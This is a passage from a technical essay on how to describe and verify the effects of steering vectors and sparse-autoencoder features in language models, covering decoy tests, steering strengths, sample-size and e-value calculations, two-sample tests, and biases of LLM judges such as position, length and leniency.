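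The inputs that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes can suggest different descriptions. One feature in Gemma was active on references to political events and milestones but promoted tokens about days, weeks and weekends. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed their tests. In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar, and in 13% they had no clear connection. In the rest, one was more general than the other or the two described different aspects of the feature. A label based on activating inputs describes when a feature is active, but may not describe its effect on the output. Likewise, the name of a difference-of-means vector may not describe the vector's effect on the output.

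None of the three methods drafted its description from steered text. A proposer that reads steered samples has more direct evidence and would probably do better on this test, provided the judge sees new samples.

Random decoys are also fairly easy to rule out. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses harder ones, and it tests actual steering vectors. One of its collections has difference-of-means vectors for 500 concepts, each built from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. Concepts of the same genre share their negative texts, so their vectors are similar (median cosine similarity 0.73). The judge must pick the correct concept from others of the same genre.

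The same work tests whether the judge relies on the texts by giving it texts produced for a different vector. If the judge relies on them, it should name that other vector. It did so for 97% of the concepts, and for 86% of the 119 personas in a second collection of vectors.

An investigator could combine decoys with the blind test by having the verifier score answers steered with several different vectors. The description "expresses personal beliefs" would separate the Hindu answers from unsteered ones, but its AUC against the gun owner's answers would be close to 0.5. A description that mentions Hinduism should separate the Hindu answers from both.

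### Labels at different strengths

A label that passes a test at one steering strength may fail at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined features labelled from the texts that activated them most. Researchers usually check such a label by steering at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered at a range of strengths in both directions and found that a different behaviour could appear.

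The paper's clearest example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose label describes the model's disclaimers that it is only an AI and differs from humans. At each steering strength, the model gave 36 answers to three questions about its interests, such as which subject it enjoys thinking about. The experiment counted disclaimers and uses of a "we" voice, in which the model mostly uses "we" instead of "I".

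| Strength | Disclaimer | "We" voice |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100%, but repetitive |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% |

At −200, about a quarter of the average activation length, every answer used the "we" voice and the text was as varied as unsteered text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the feature looks in ordinary use but misses some of its effects. This seems right. The label correctly predicts that pushing against the feature will reduce disclaimers, although most answers at −200 still contained one, but it doesn't predict the "we" voice. Steering with a positive strength couldn't have confirmed the label on these prompts either, because almost every unsteered answer already had a disclaimer.

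A second example, in Qwen3 1.7B, is less convincing. Steering at +500 with another disclaimer feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 87.5% to 34.4%, although the label would suggest an increase. The answers instead sounded like a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so the model breaking down may explain much of the change.

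A common automatic check for broken text missed this, flagging none of the 96 answers. It looks for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that measuring the variety of words in each answer worked much better. They also tried measuring how probable the steered text was under the unsteered model, but this was misleading because repeated phrases are easy to predict, while fluent text in an unexpected style is not.

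It is unclear how common such switches are. The researchers generated 12,000 answers to screen 50 Qwen features and found one new candidate, which turned out to be a string of words separated by commas. They don't take this as evidence that switches are rare, because Qwen's text had already become repetitive at the strengths where a new style might have appeared. They haven't run the same screen on Gemma, where it would be more informative.

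They also had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the Qwen feature without telling it where the samples came from. It produced labels about introspection and personal growth from four texts where the feature was most active. Two independent runs on 12 texts steered at +500 gave the same label, "introspective philosophical contemplation framing applied indiscriminately to any topic". The label from the steered texts seems more useful for steering with the feature. But the steered texts included recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, while the others all came from introspective questions, so only the steered texts could have shown that the style spreads to any topic. They also didn't test the new label on held-out samples.

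The study also compares features with random directions. For one Qwen feature linked to philosophical vocabulary, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated text with the feature at −1,000 and with 50 random vectors that disturbed the activations by the same amount. Word variety fell to 0.65 of its normal level in both cases. "Uses a narrower vocabulary" would therefore describe the steered samples accurately and could easily pass a test against unsteered ones, even though the effect isn't specific to the feature. In a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, variety fell to 0.27 of its normal level with a feature and 0.90 with random vectors, so most of the loss was specific to the feature. A test can distinguish these cases only if it includes samples steered with random vectors.

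## How many samples a description needs

The number of samples needed ranges from a few dozen responses to several thousand, depending on the task. The proposer needs enough samples to pick out a recurring behaviour, and the verifier needs enough held-out samples to rule out chance. An investigator may also want to test whether the steered and unsteered outputs differ detectably at all.

### Noticing a behaviour

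Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction r of steered responses and never in unsteered ones. If the responses are independent, the chance that n of them include at least one example is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Kempf and colleagues found harmful advice in 3.4% of cases. At that rate, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.966¹⁰, or 29%, in ten responses and 50% in twenty. A 95% chance requires about 87 responses (ln 0.05 / ln 0.966). For any rare behaviour with rate r, the number of responses needed for a 95% chance is approximately 3/r.

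One appearance of a feature is rarely enough, because every response has features that the others lack, and a proposer looking for a general difference has no reason to pick this one. A shocking response might be an exception. The table also shows the chance of getting three examples, since three is a guess at how many a proposer would need to see a pattern.

| Steered responses read | At least one example | At least three examples |
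|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |
| 87 | 95% | 57% |
| 184 | 99.8% | 95% |

People face the same problem when they read samples themselves. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models for *Beyond One Output* and found that they often read five to ten outputs to get a feel for a model's behaviour. A behaviour must occur in at least 26% of outputs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in ten.

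### Do proposers benefit from more samples?

There is little direct evidence that proposers write better descriptions when they read more samples at once. Pope and colleagues showed their proposer 10, 20 or 30 responses from each model. When the proposer was not told to avoid themes already covered, 128, 124 and 125 of the 135 descriptions of the distilled model passed the test. For the model with edited facts, the numbers were 25, 18 and 29, so neither series shows a trend.

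This range is too narrow to show how many samples rare behaviours need. If a behaviour appears in 3.4% of responses, going from 10 responses to 30 only raises the chance of seeing at least three examples from 0.4% to 8%. The distilled model also differed from the original on so many answers that ten were probably plenty.

In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer an altered mathematical rule from up to 512 examples. GPT-5 improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off, while the accuracy of Llama 3 8B dropped sharply after 128. *MIR-Bench* (2025), which also tests rule inference, used up to 2,048 examples, and most of its 15 models stopped improving at 256 or fewer, well before they filled their context windows. But the examples in these tasks are meant to illustrate the rule, so a few dozen can be enough to identify it. A larger set helps more when only 3% of responses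 show a behaviour, because the others give no information about it.

A proposer with a large set of samples also has to track how often things occur. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa et al., 2025) tested this by asking models questions about a long collection of short texts, such as which category was most common. Most models scored below 50% when the collection reached 128,000 tokens, the length of about 250 responses of 500 tokens each. The models could easily label individual texts but had difficulty picking out the relevant ones and combining the results. DeepSeek-R1 often gave no answer, apparently because it ran out of tokens trying to label every text.

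Newer models probably do better than these. But the questions in Oolong specified what to count, and a proposer also has to think of the category. It seems safer to have the proposer take notes on one pair at a time, as Kempf and colleagues did, and leave the counting to ordinary code. With 1,000 pairs and a rate of 3.4%, this should produce about 34 notes on the same behaviour.

### Confirming a description

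Suppose a description is true of a share p₁ of steered responses and p₀ of unsteered ones. The number of responses needed on each side is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z₁ is how many standard errors from zero the measured difference must be to count as significant. z₂ is a margin that depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84, so (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.85. The formula assumes independent responses and a verifier that makes no mistakes.

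To tell a rate of 10% from a rate of 5%, the calculation is

n = 7.85 · (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.05² ≈ 430

A one-sided test reduces this to about 340. Detecting a large effect takes far fewer responses. For rates of 50% and 20%, the two-sided formula gives 36.

Testing many candidates requires more samples. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 60 candidates each one has to pass at 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This raises z₁ to 3.34 and n to about 960. All 60 candidates can share the same 1,920 responses, but the verifier then has to make 115,200 judgements. Screening the candidates on a small set and testing only the best five on new responses takes fewer judgements. With five tests, n is about 640 and the final round takes 6,400 judgements, though the screening may discard some true descriptions.

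When the verifier gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, Pope and colleagues suggest a similar formula for the total number of judgements, N, split equally between the two sides:

N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / [3 (AUC − 0.5)²]

Their test is one-sided, so z₁ is 1.645 for a single description. Detecting an AUC of 0.62 with 80% power then takes 144 judgements for one description, and 412 with a Bonferroni correction for 135. (The formula assumes that few scores are tied. For yes-or-no verdicts on a rare behaviour, it greatly overstates the number needed.)

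Every Persona description of the model trained to forget Harry Potter failed this strict test. With 400 judgements, a single description needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, so the model may have changed in ways too slight for the test to confirm.

### Spending samples where they help

Checking a description uses samples that could have been used to find other descriptions. Madras, Wang and colleagues measured this tradeoff in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) for several methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. They tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Without a statistical test, the false discovery rates ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95. Reserving half of the queries for testing lowered the rates to around the 0.1 target, but the methods then found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

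Part of the waste comes from giving every candidate the same number of queries. It would be better to stop early on the hopeless ones, but checking an ordinary p-value after every batch gives luck many chances to produce a significant result. Madras and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. One way to get it from a p-value is

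e = κ · p^(κ − 1)

with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. The e-values from successive batches can be multiplied, so two such batches give 25. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the investigator looks.

The drawback is that any single check requires stronger evidence. A p-value of 0.01 would pass an ordinary test, but an e-value of 5 is well short of the 20 needed here. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, drops a candidate if its e-value falls below 0.99 and stops testing it after three batches or once its e-value reaches 50. A final step then selects discoveries from all the candidates. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same limit on false discoveries. This approach should suit steering vectors well, because the investigator can always generate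 another batch.

### The cost of verifier errors

A verifier that makes mistakes needs more samples. Suppose it recognises 80% of the responses that show the behaviour (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 90% of those that don't (its specificity). If the true rate is p, the verifier will report a rate of

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

A true rate of 10% becomes 17%, and 5% becomes 13.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.5, and the false alarms add noise. The formula now gives

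n = 7.85 · (0.1411 + 0.1168) / 0.035² ≈ 1,650

which is almost four times as many as with a perfect verifier. The table shows other cases, all for a single two-sided test with 80% power.

| True rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Responses per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 100% | 100% | 430 |
| 10% and 5% | 80% | 90% | 1,650 |
| 10% and 5% | 100% | 90% | 1,080 |
| 10% and 5% | 80% | 99% | 640 |
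| 3.4% and 0% | 100% | 100% | 220 |
| 3.4% and 0% | 80% | 90% | 2,750 |

For rare behaviours, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every example. Raising the specificity from 90% to 99% saves about 1,000 responses per side, while raising the sensitivity to 100% saves fewer than 600. A narrowly worded description may therefore be easier to confirm than a loose one, even if it misses some real cases. These figures assume that the verifier makes errors at the same rates on steered and unsteered text. If it doesn't, the difference in error rates can look like an effect of the vector, and more samples won't remove it.

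Judging several responses in one prompt makes large samples cheaper. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026), eight models classified 3,962 tweets that experts had already labelled. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy with one tweet per prompt.

However, verdicts from the same batch aren't independent. In *Judged in Company* (2026), five models rated texts in batches on three tasks, including harmfulness. Replacing the other texts in a batch changed between 13% and 32% of the ratings. Average accuracy can stay the same if the changes go in both directions, but a batch that makes the verifier stricter affects every verdict in that batch. Each batch should contain equal numbers of steered and unsteered responses in random order, so that neither kind is judged in strict batches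 more often.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

Responses to the same prompt also resemble one another, so ten of them can contain little more information than one. When Reif and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of an invented historical figure, it named most of the characters Elara. When they asked it to name a Greek god or goddess, it consistently chose Zeus, even at high temperatures.

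The design effect measures this loss. If there are m responses to each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative about the average rate. For example, with a total of 430 responses and ρ = 0.2:

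| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 1 | 1 | 430 |
| 43 | 10 | 2.8 | 154 |
| 10 | 43 | 9.4 | 46 |

Ten prompts could never be worth more than 10/0.2, or 50, independent responses, no matter how many times the model answered them.

Using the same prompts for both sets recovers some of this loss. A prompt about medicines may lead to warnings with or without the vector, and that similarity cancels out when the investigator subtracts one verdict from the other. With one steered and one unsteered response per prompt, the formula for n becomes

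n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) − 2c] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where c is the covariance between the two verdicts. If their correlation is 0.5 and the rates are 10% and 5%, c is about 0.033 and n falls from 430 to about 230 prompts. The test has to use the pairs as well. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no verdicts by counting only the prompts where the two verdicts differ.

Pairing doesn't help when the vector's effect varies between prompts. The invented vector that made warnings more common on two thirds of prompts and less common on the rest had an average effect of about 17 percentage points, with a standard deviation between prompts of 47 points. With ten prompts, the standard error is 47/√10, or 15 points, even if the investigator measures the effect on each prompt perfectly. With 100 prompts, it is below 5 points. The best way to estimate an average effect is therefore usually to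 generate one pair of responses for each of many prompts. Repeated responses to the same prompt are useful for finding out what the vector does on that prompt.

### Testing for any difference

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution, without specifying how they might differ. Almost any steering vector changes the model's output probabilities at least slightly, so the useful question is whether the difference is large enough to detect in the text. An investigator who runs the model can measure much smaller changes by comparing next-token probabilities directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this for models behind a commercial API, using only the first token of each response.

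The simplest test for whole texts is to train a classifier to tell steered from unsteered responses and measure its accuracy on held-out ones. If the two distributions were the same, the expected accuracy would be 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n) for n held-out responses. With 400 held-out responses, the standard error is 2.5 points, so an accuracy of 55% would be significant. Training the classifier requires additional responses.

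A kernel test needs no training. It uses a function k, called a kernel, that measures how similar two texts are, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average k within set P) + (average k within set Q) − 2 · (average k between P and Q)

Suppose two unsteered answers have the same token in 12% of positions, two steered answers in 13%, and a steered and an unsteered answer in 10%. The MMD is then 0.12 + 0.13 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.05. To see whether chance could explain this value, the investigator shuffles the steered and unsteered labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

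*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this test to check whether companies that offer access to a language model have altered it. The kernel counted the positions where two answers had the same token. The test compared 250 answers from each version, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. Each prompt was a request to continue a short extract from Wikipedia, and each answer had at most 50 tokens. The test detected changes such as reduced numerical precision or a hidden watermark with a median power of 77.4%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half of the time, even when the training data consisted of code.

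The choice of kernel matters a lot with so few samples. A kernel that equals 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise can in theory detect any difference, but 250 long answers may contain no exact repeats. *AgentProv* (2026) can use this kind of kernel because it records only which of a few options a model picks, so repeats are common.

Gao and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt, so their kernel test needs several answers per prompt. The best design for confirming a description is the opposite, with one pair of answers to each of many prompts. An investigator who wants to do both could generate ten answers to each of 25 prompts for the kernel test and one pair for each of several hundred other prompts for the verifier.

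Other tests compare one measurable property at a time. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 fictional reviews with each of five models and compared features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is sensitive to changes in a feature's spread as well as its average. A positive result shows which feature changed, so it is close to a description, but the test can't detect changes in features it doesn't measure.

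*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) used a single score, toxicity, to detect changes in models whose safety training had been partly undone. A small network learned from earlier batches how the scores differed, and evidence accumulated across batches, much as with e-values. Large changes took a few hundred prompts to detect. For the versions closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time with up to 2,000 samples. The user can also set a tolerance so that the test flags only differences above a chosen size. This is useful for steering vectors because a large enough sample will reveal even differences too small to matter.

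### When a detected difference has no description

A two-sample test can detect a difference that every proposer fails to describe, such as the hidden watermark in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A watermark of this kind makes some tokens slightly more likely at each step, according to a rule that looks random to a reader. A test that combines evidence from thousands of tokens can detect it, but the watermarked answers needn't differ in topic, tone or format, so no ordinary description would separate them from the others. A steering vector can similarly shift many word choices by a small amount each. A positive test shows that the text has changed, but it may not be possible to describe the change in a short sentence.

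A verifier can also detect a difference that a kernel test misses. A behaviour with a rate of 3.4% would appear about eight times in 250 steered responses. Eight unusual responses would barely affect the average similarity between texts, so a kernel test could easily miss them. But if a verifier with the right description found all eight and none among 250 unsteered responses, the probability of such a split by chance would be less than 1 in 250.

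## How the judging model biases a description

More samples don't help if a judge makes the same mistake on all of them. Testing on held-out samples will usually expose a false description that the proposer drafted, but no later step can recover a true one that the proposer missed. The verifier repeats its mistakes on held-out samples, so a description can pass a significance test because of them.

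### Obvious differences and vague wording

Proposers tend to report what is easiest to see, so stating a goal helped a lot on D5's problems with an obvious decoy difference. GPT-5 showed the same tendency. When Pope and colleagues didn't tell it to avoid themes it had already covered, its descriptions shared slightly more vocabulary with one another.

A proposer will also describe some other difference when the main change does not appear in the samples. For the Gemma model trained to assume a female user, the language-model method of Kempf and colleagues generated the description that the model made more factual errors. This description applied to 26.5% of prompts and identified the right model in 72% of those cases. A list of descriptions that pass may therefore omit the main effect.

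A description can also be too vague. Kempf and colleagues give "produces better responses" as an example of a description too abstract to be useful, and heavier use of the pipe character as one that is too narrow. They had three language models rate each description's abstraction from 1 to 5. The description about tables scored 3.0 and the one about pipes and hyphens scored 1.33. Kempf and colleagues trust these ratings only for ranking descriptions, which seems right, since a 3.0 has no clear meaning on its own.

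The proposer's prompt can discourage vagueness by asking for claims that someone could check in a single response, along with the ID numbers of the samples that support each claim. GPT-5 gave such numbers in its description of the Hindu persona, so a reader could look up the responses it cited. It also helps to run the verifier on the samples that the proposer read. Kempf and colleagues call the share of descriptions that pass this check the acceptance rate. Passing is only weak evidence that a description is right, but one that fails on the samples it was drafted from was probably wrong from the start.

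### Expectations from the prompt

If the prompt contains the name "the honesty vector", the proposer is likely to look for honesty. Nobody seems to have measured this for steering vectors, but there is evidence from other tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which words such as "more" or "less" in comparative mathematics problems biased the model's answer towards the word used, even when the differently worded questions were logically equivalent. Asking in the prompt how set B is more cautious could have a similar effect.

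Labels on the texts can also bias the judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge a text was its own work or another model's shifted its scores in both directions. The label "steered" might lead a judge to expect something odd.

A stated goal can bias the proposer in the same way, which is another reason to run it without one first. It is also best to leave out the vector's name. To see how much the name matters, an investigator can run the proposer again with a wrong name. If "the honesty vector" and "the politeness vector" lead to different descriptions of the same samples, the descriptions depend partly on the name.

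### Broken text

Steering often damages the text at the strengths where its effect is clearest. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) steered three models that generate both text and images, using a range of strengths up to a maximum where each model's output became incoherent. The intended concept was most visible in the text at about 40% of the maximum strength, where fluency had dropped to about three quarters of its normal level.

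A proposer can mistake this damage for the vector's meaning. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from sharp and low-resolution images and added it while the model wrote text. The text became shorter and less detailed, mentioned things being "blurry" and sometimes expressed confusion. These changes may reflect low resolution carried over into writing, but a damaged model might also produce short, confused answers. They tried other steering vectors, which shortened the text much less or not at all. This is good evidence that the brevity was specific to this vector, though they report the check only for length, not confusion.

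A separate label for broken text also helps. The judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, which sorts steered answers into normal, concept-related and corrupted, agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 responses. It was least reliable when it called a response normal, with 21 correct out of 25, and did better on corrupted text, with 50 correct out of 51. This task is easier than most verification, because half of the sample was corrupted and the judge was given the concept to look for. Only one person annotated the responses, so the study can't show how often two people would disagree.

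### The order of the texts

A verifier that compares two texts may favour one position over the other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. They showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. This position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kempf and colleagues used to compare models, scored 0.125.

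An invented example shows what a bias of 0.125 would do to a description. Suppose the verifier picks the first text on a quarter of all pairs, whatever the texts contain, and judges the other pairs on their merits. If the steered text always comes first, a useless description will have an accuracy of

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%

which would be significant with 100 pairs. In random order, the same description gets 50%. Random order has a cost, however, because a description with a true accuracy of 80% will appear to have one of only 72.5%. Kempf and colleagues did randomise the order, so this bias could have hidden some differences from them but is unlikely to have created any.

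A judge's position bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which showed the same model pairs of summaries in both orders, it chose the second position both times in 273 cases and the first both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but on the summaries it chose the second position both times in 794 cases and the first both times in one.

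Stronger judges are usually less affected by the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. Swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts from a very small Qwen model and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges. According to the review of reward modelling, the bias also tends to be strongest when two answers are close in quality. Faint steering effects produce such pairs, so verdicts on them are especially prone to this bias.

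Repeating a question with the options in the same order doesn't reveal a judge's position bias. Norman and colleagues found that the two judges with the largest position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts every time.

Order can bias a judging model even when it scores one text at a time instead of comparing texts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that choosing from a list of possible scores is a multiple-choice question, and all six judges in the study favoured certain positions in the list. The remedy is to vary the order of the options so that each score appears equally often in each position.

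### Length and familiar text

Many steering vectors change the length of the text, so a verifier that favours long answers could find effects that aren't there. Recent measurements differ on how common this bias is. Norman and colleagues correlated 21 judges' verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers, and every correlation was less than 0.011. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* instead added harmless padding to the answers. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The padding test seems more informative because it changes only the length. In a correlation across ordinary answers, differences in quality can hide an effect of length.

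In both experiments, the judge was asked which answer was better. A verifier has to decide which one fits a description, so length should matter little for "is in German" and more for "is thorough". One check is whether the verifier can still use the description to identify the steered output when both outputs are of similar length. This isn't conclusive, since those pairs may come from the prompts that the vector affected least.

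Judges may also favour their own writing. *UDA* (2025) compared how judges rated their own answers with how other judges rated them, and found differences from −38% to +90%. These differences are hard to interpret because a model's own answers may actually be better or worse. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, GPT-5.5 gave its own texts an average of 5.78 and other models' texts 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own texts 3.68 and others 4.35. The apparent self-preference disappeared under better controls. One such control, proposed in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), is to check whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than equally wrong answers from a similar model.

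Steered and unsteered answers come from the same model, so ordinary self-preference shouldn't favour either set, but a related bias might. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses evidence that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. If the verifier is the unsteered version of the steered model, the unsteered answers are the easiest for it to predict. That could affect descriptions such as "is clear" or "is sensible", although none of these experiments used steered text.

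### Lenient verdicts

Judges recognise most correct answers but reject few wrong ones, which *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls agreeableness bias. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites rejection rates below 25% for wrong answers. *OSReward* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges that check whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task, and this was the most common error for every judge. Judges are prone to the same mistake when a description has several parts, because a response may fit only some of them.

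The examples in a judging model's prompt can make it more lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model that judged answers about videos, varying the share of "yes" verdicts among the examples in its prompt. When most of the examples were "yes", the model accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than people did. When most were "no", its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate.

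If a lenient verifier makes errors at the same rates on steered and unsteered answers, it shrinks the true difference between them but doesn't create a false one, as in the sample-size calculations. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 25%, a true difference of 50 percentage points shrinks to 10. A vague description makes this worse, because a lenient verifier can interpret "gives a thoughtful answer" to fit nearly every response in both sets. Leniency does more harm in a test without unsteered answers, such as the 0-to-2 score of Hiramatsu and colleagues.

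False differences appear when the error rates are unequal. Suppose a vector makes answers gloomier without adding any warnings, so that 10% of the answers in both sets contain a warning. The verifier recognises 80% of the real warnings. It also mistakes 10% of the other unsteered answers for warnings, and 20% of the other steered ones because of their gloomy tone. It will report

unsteered: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 17%

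steered: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 26%

With 500 answers in each set, this 9-point difference is more than three standard errors from zero, so the description "contains a warning" would pass, both on these samples and on new ones.

### Machine verdicts and human verdicts

In D5, Zhong and colleagues measured each description's validity with both crowdworkers and a verifier, Flan-T5. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 71% and an ordinary correlation of 66%, so Flan-T5 ordered the descriptions roughly as people did. But its values were higher than the crowdworkers' for all five examples the paper discusses in detail.

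| Description | Crowdworkers | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Has an informal tone | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Equal error rates on the two collections can't explain this, because they would have made Flan-T5's differences smaller than the true ones. Flan-T5 probably produced more false positives on the collection that the description was supposed to fit. For example, it might have counted other complaints about cramped seats as complaints about legroom. The crowdworkers' mistakes could also account for part of the gap, since random errors shrink the differences that people report.

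Selection makes the problem worse. The system kept only descriptions with a large difference according to Flan-T5, which favours descriptions that Flan-T5's errors happen to help. Zhong and colleagues chose 21 of the accepted descriptions for human checking, partly because they seemed likely to pass with fewer than 200 samples. All 21 had passed the automatic test with p-values below 0.001, but only 13 passed the human check. A larger human sample might have confirmed some of the other eight.

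In another experiment, they trained Flan-T5 to propose descriptions that Flan-T5 itself would score highly. The average difference rose from 0.22 to 0.37 when Flan-T5 judged the descriptions, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 when people did. Most of the apparent improvement came from finding descriptions that suited the verifier. Current models judge text far better than Flan-T5, so these gap sizes are out of date, but the same bias still affects anyone who drafts many descriptions and keeps the ones that a single verifier scores highest.

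### Three verifiers on the same descriptions

Pope and colleagues repeated their tests of three changed models with two other verifiers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over the three prompt sets.

| Change | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
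| Unlearning Harry Potter | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three verifiers ranked the changes in the same order, which supports the study's broad conclusions, but the count for the edited model depends heavily on the verifier. Qwen's AUC values for that model were significantly higher than those of the other two verifiers on all three prompt sets. Since the verifiers' input didn't identify which model had written each answer, leniency alone couldn't have produced the higher values. The weaker verifiers probably missed real differences, so a description that fails with a weaker verifier may be worth testing again with a better one.

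The verifiers agreed less about individual descriptions. For the distilled and edited models, the correlation between Qwen's AUC values and another verifier's ranged from 0.59 to 0.91. Of the 27 Persona descriptions that Qwen ranked highest, the other verifiers also had 14 or 15 in their top 27. On BOLD, they shared 8 of Qwen's top 10. For the unlearned model, where there was little to find, they shared only 3 or 4 of the top 10 on BOLD, not much more than the two expected by chance. The exact ranking of descriptions is therefore not very reliable when the effect is weak.

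### A judge that gains nothing from spotting steered text

Even without labels, a judge might recognise steered text by its odd phrasing and pick it whenever it is asked which text shows more of something. Zeng and colleagues designed their judge to prevent this. Each of their concepts has two poles, such as happy and sad. They give the judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a steered and an unsteered output in random order and ask which shows more of one pole, chosen at random. If the vector pushes towards "happy", the steered output is the right answer to "which is happier?" but the wrong answer to "which is sadder?", so a judge that always picked the steered output would be right only half the time.

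The prompt also tells the judge to ignore style, grammar and quality, and to answer "Tie" unless the difference is obvious at a glance. It includes ten examples, with the correct answers spread evenly among the steered output, the unsteered output and a tie. This is a sensible precaution, given how much a surplus of "yes" examples affected the judge of answers about videos. Ties and wrong answers both score zero. A judge that guessed and never answered "Tie" would average 0.5, so scores near that level are weak evidence of an effect.

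To check the judge, three people reviewed each of 320 pairs, half of them text and half images, under the same blind conditions. The judge's agreement with the majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from how often each side gives each answer. The correction matters most for rare behaviours. If 5% of responses contain a warning, a verifier that always answers "no" agrees with people 95% of the time and has a kappa of zero. A value of 0.62 is respectable but leaves plenty of disagreement. The 94% accuracy on sorting out corrupted text corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91, which fits with that being the easier task.

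This design needs a concept with two known poles, which an unfamiliar vector doesn't have. Asking the verifier which text fits a candidate description better in half of the questions, and which fits it worse in the other half, can give much the same protection.

### A procedure for controlling bias

The following controls deal with different biases, so it makes sense to use all of them for a description that matters.

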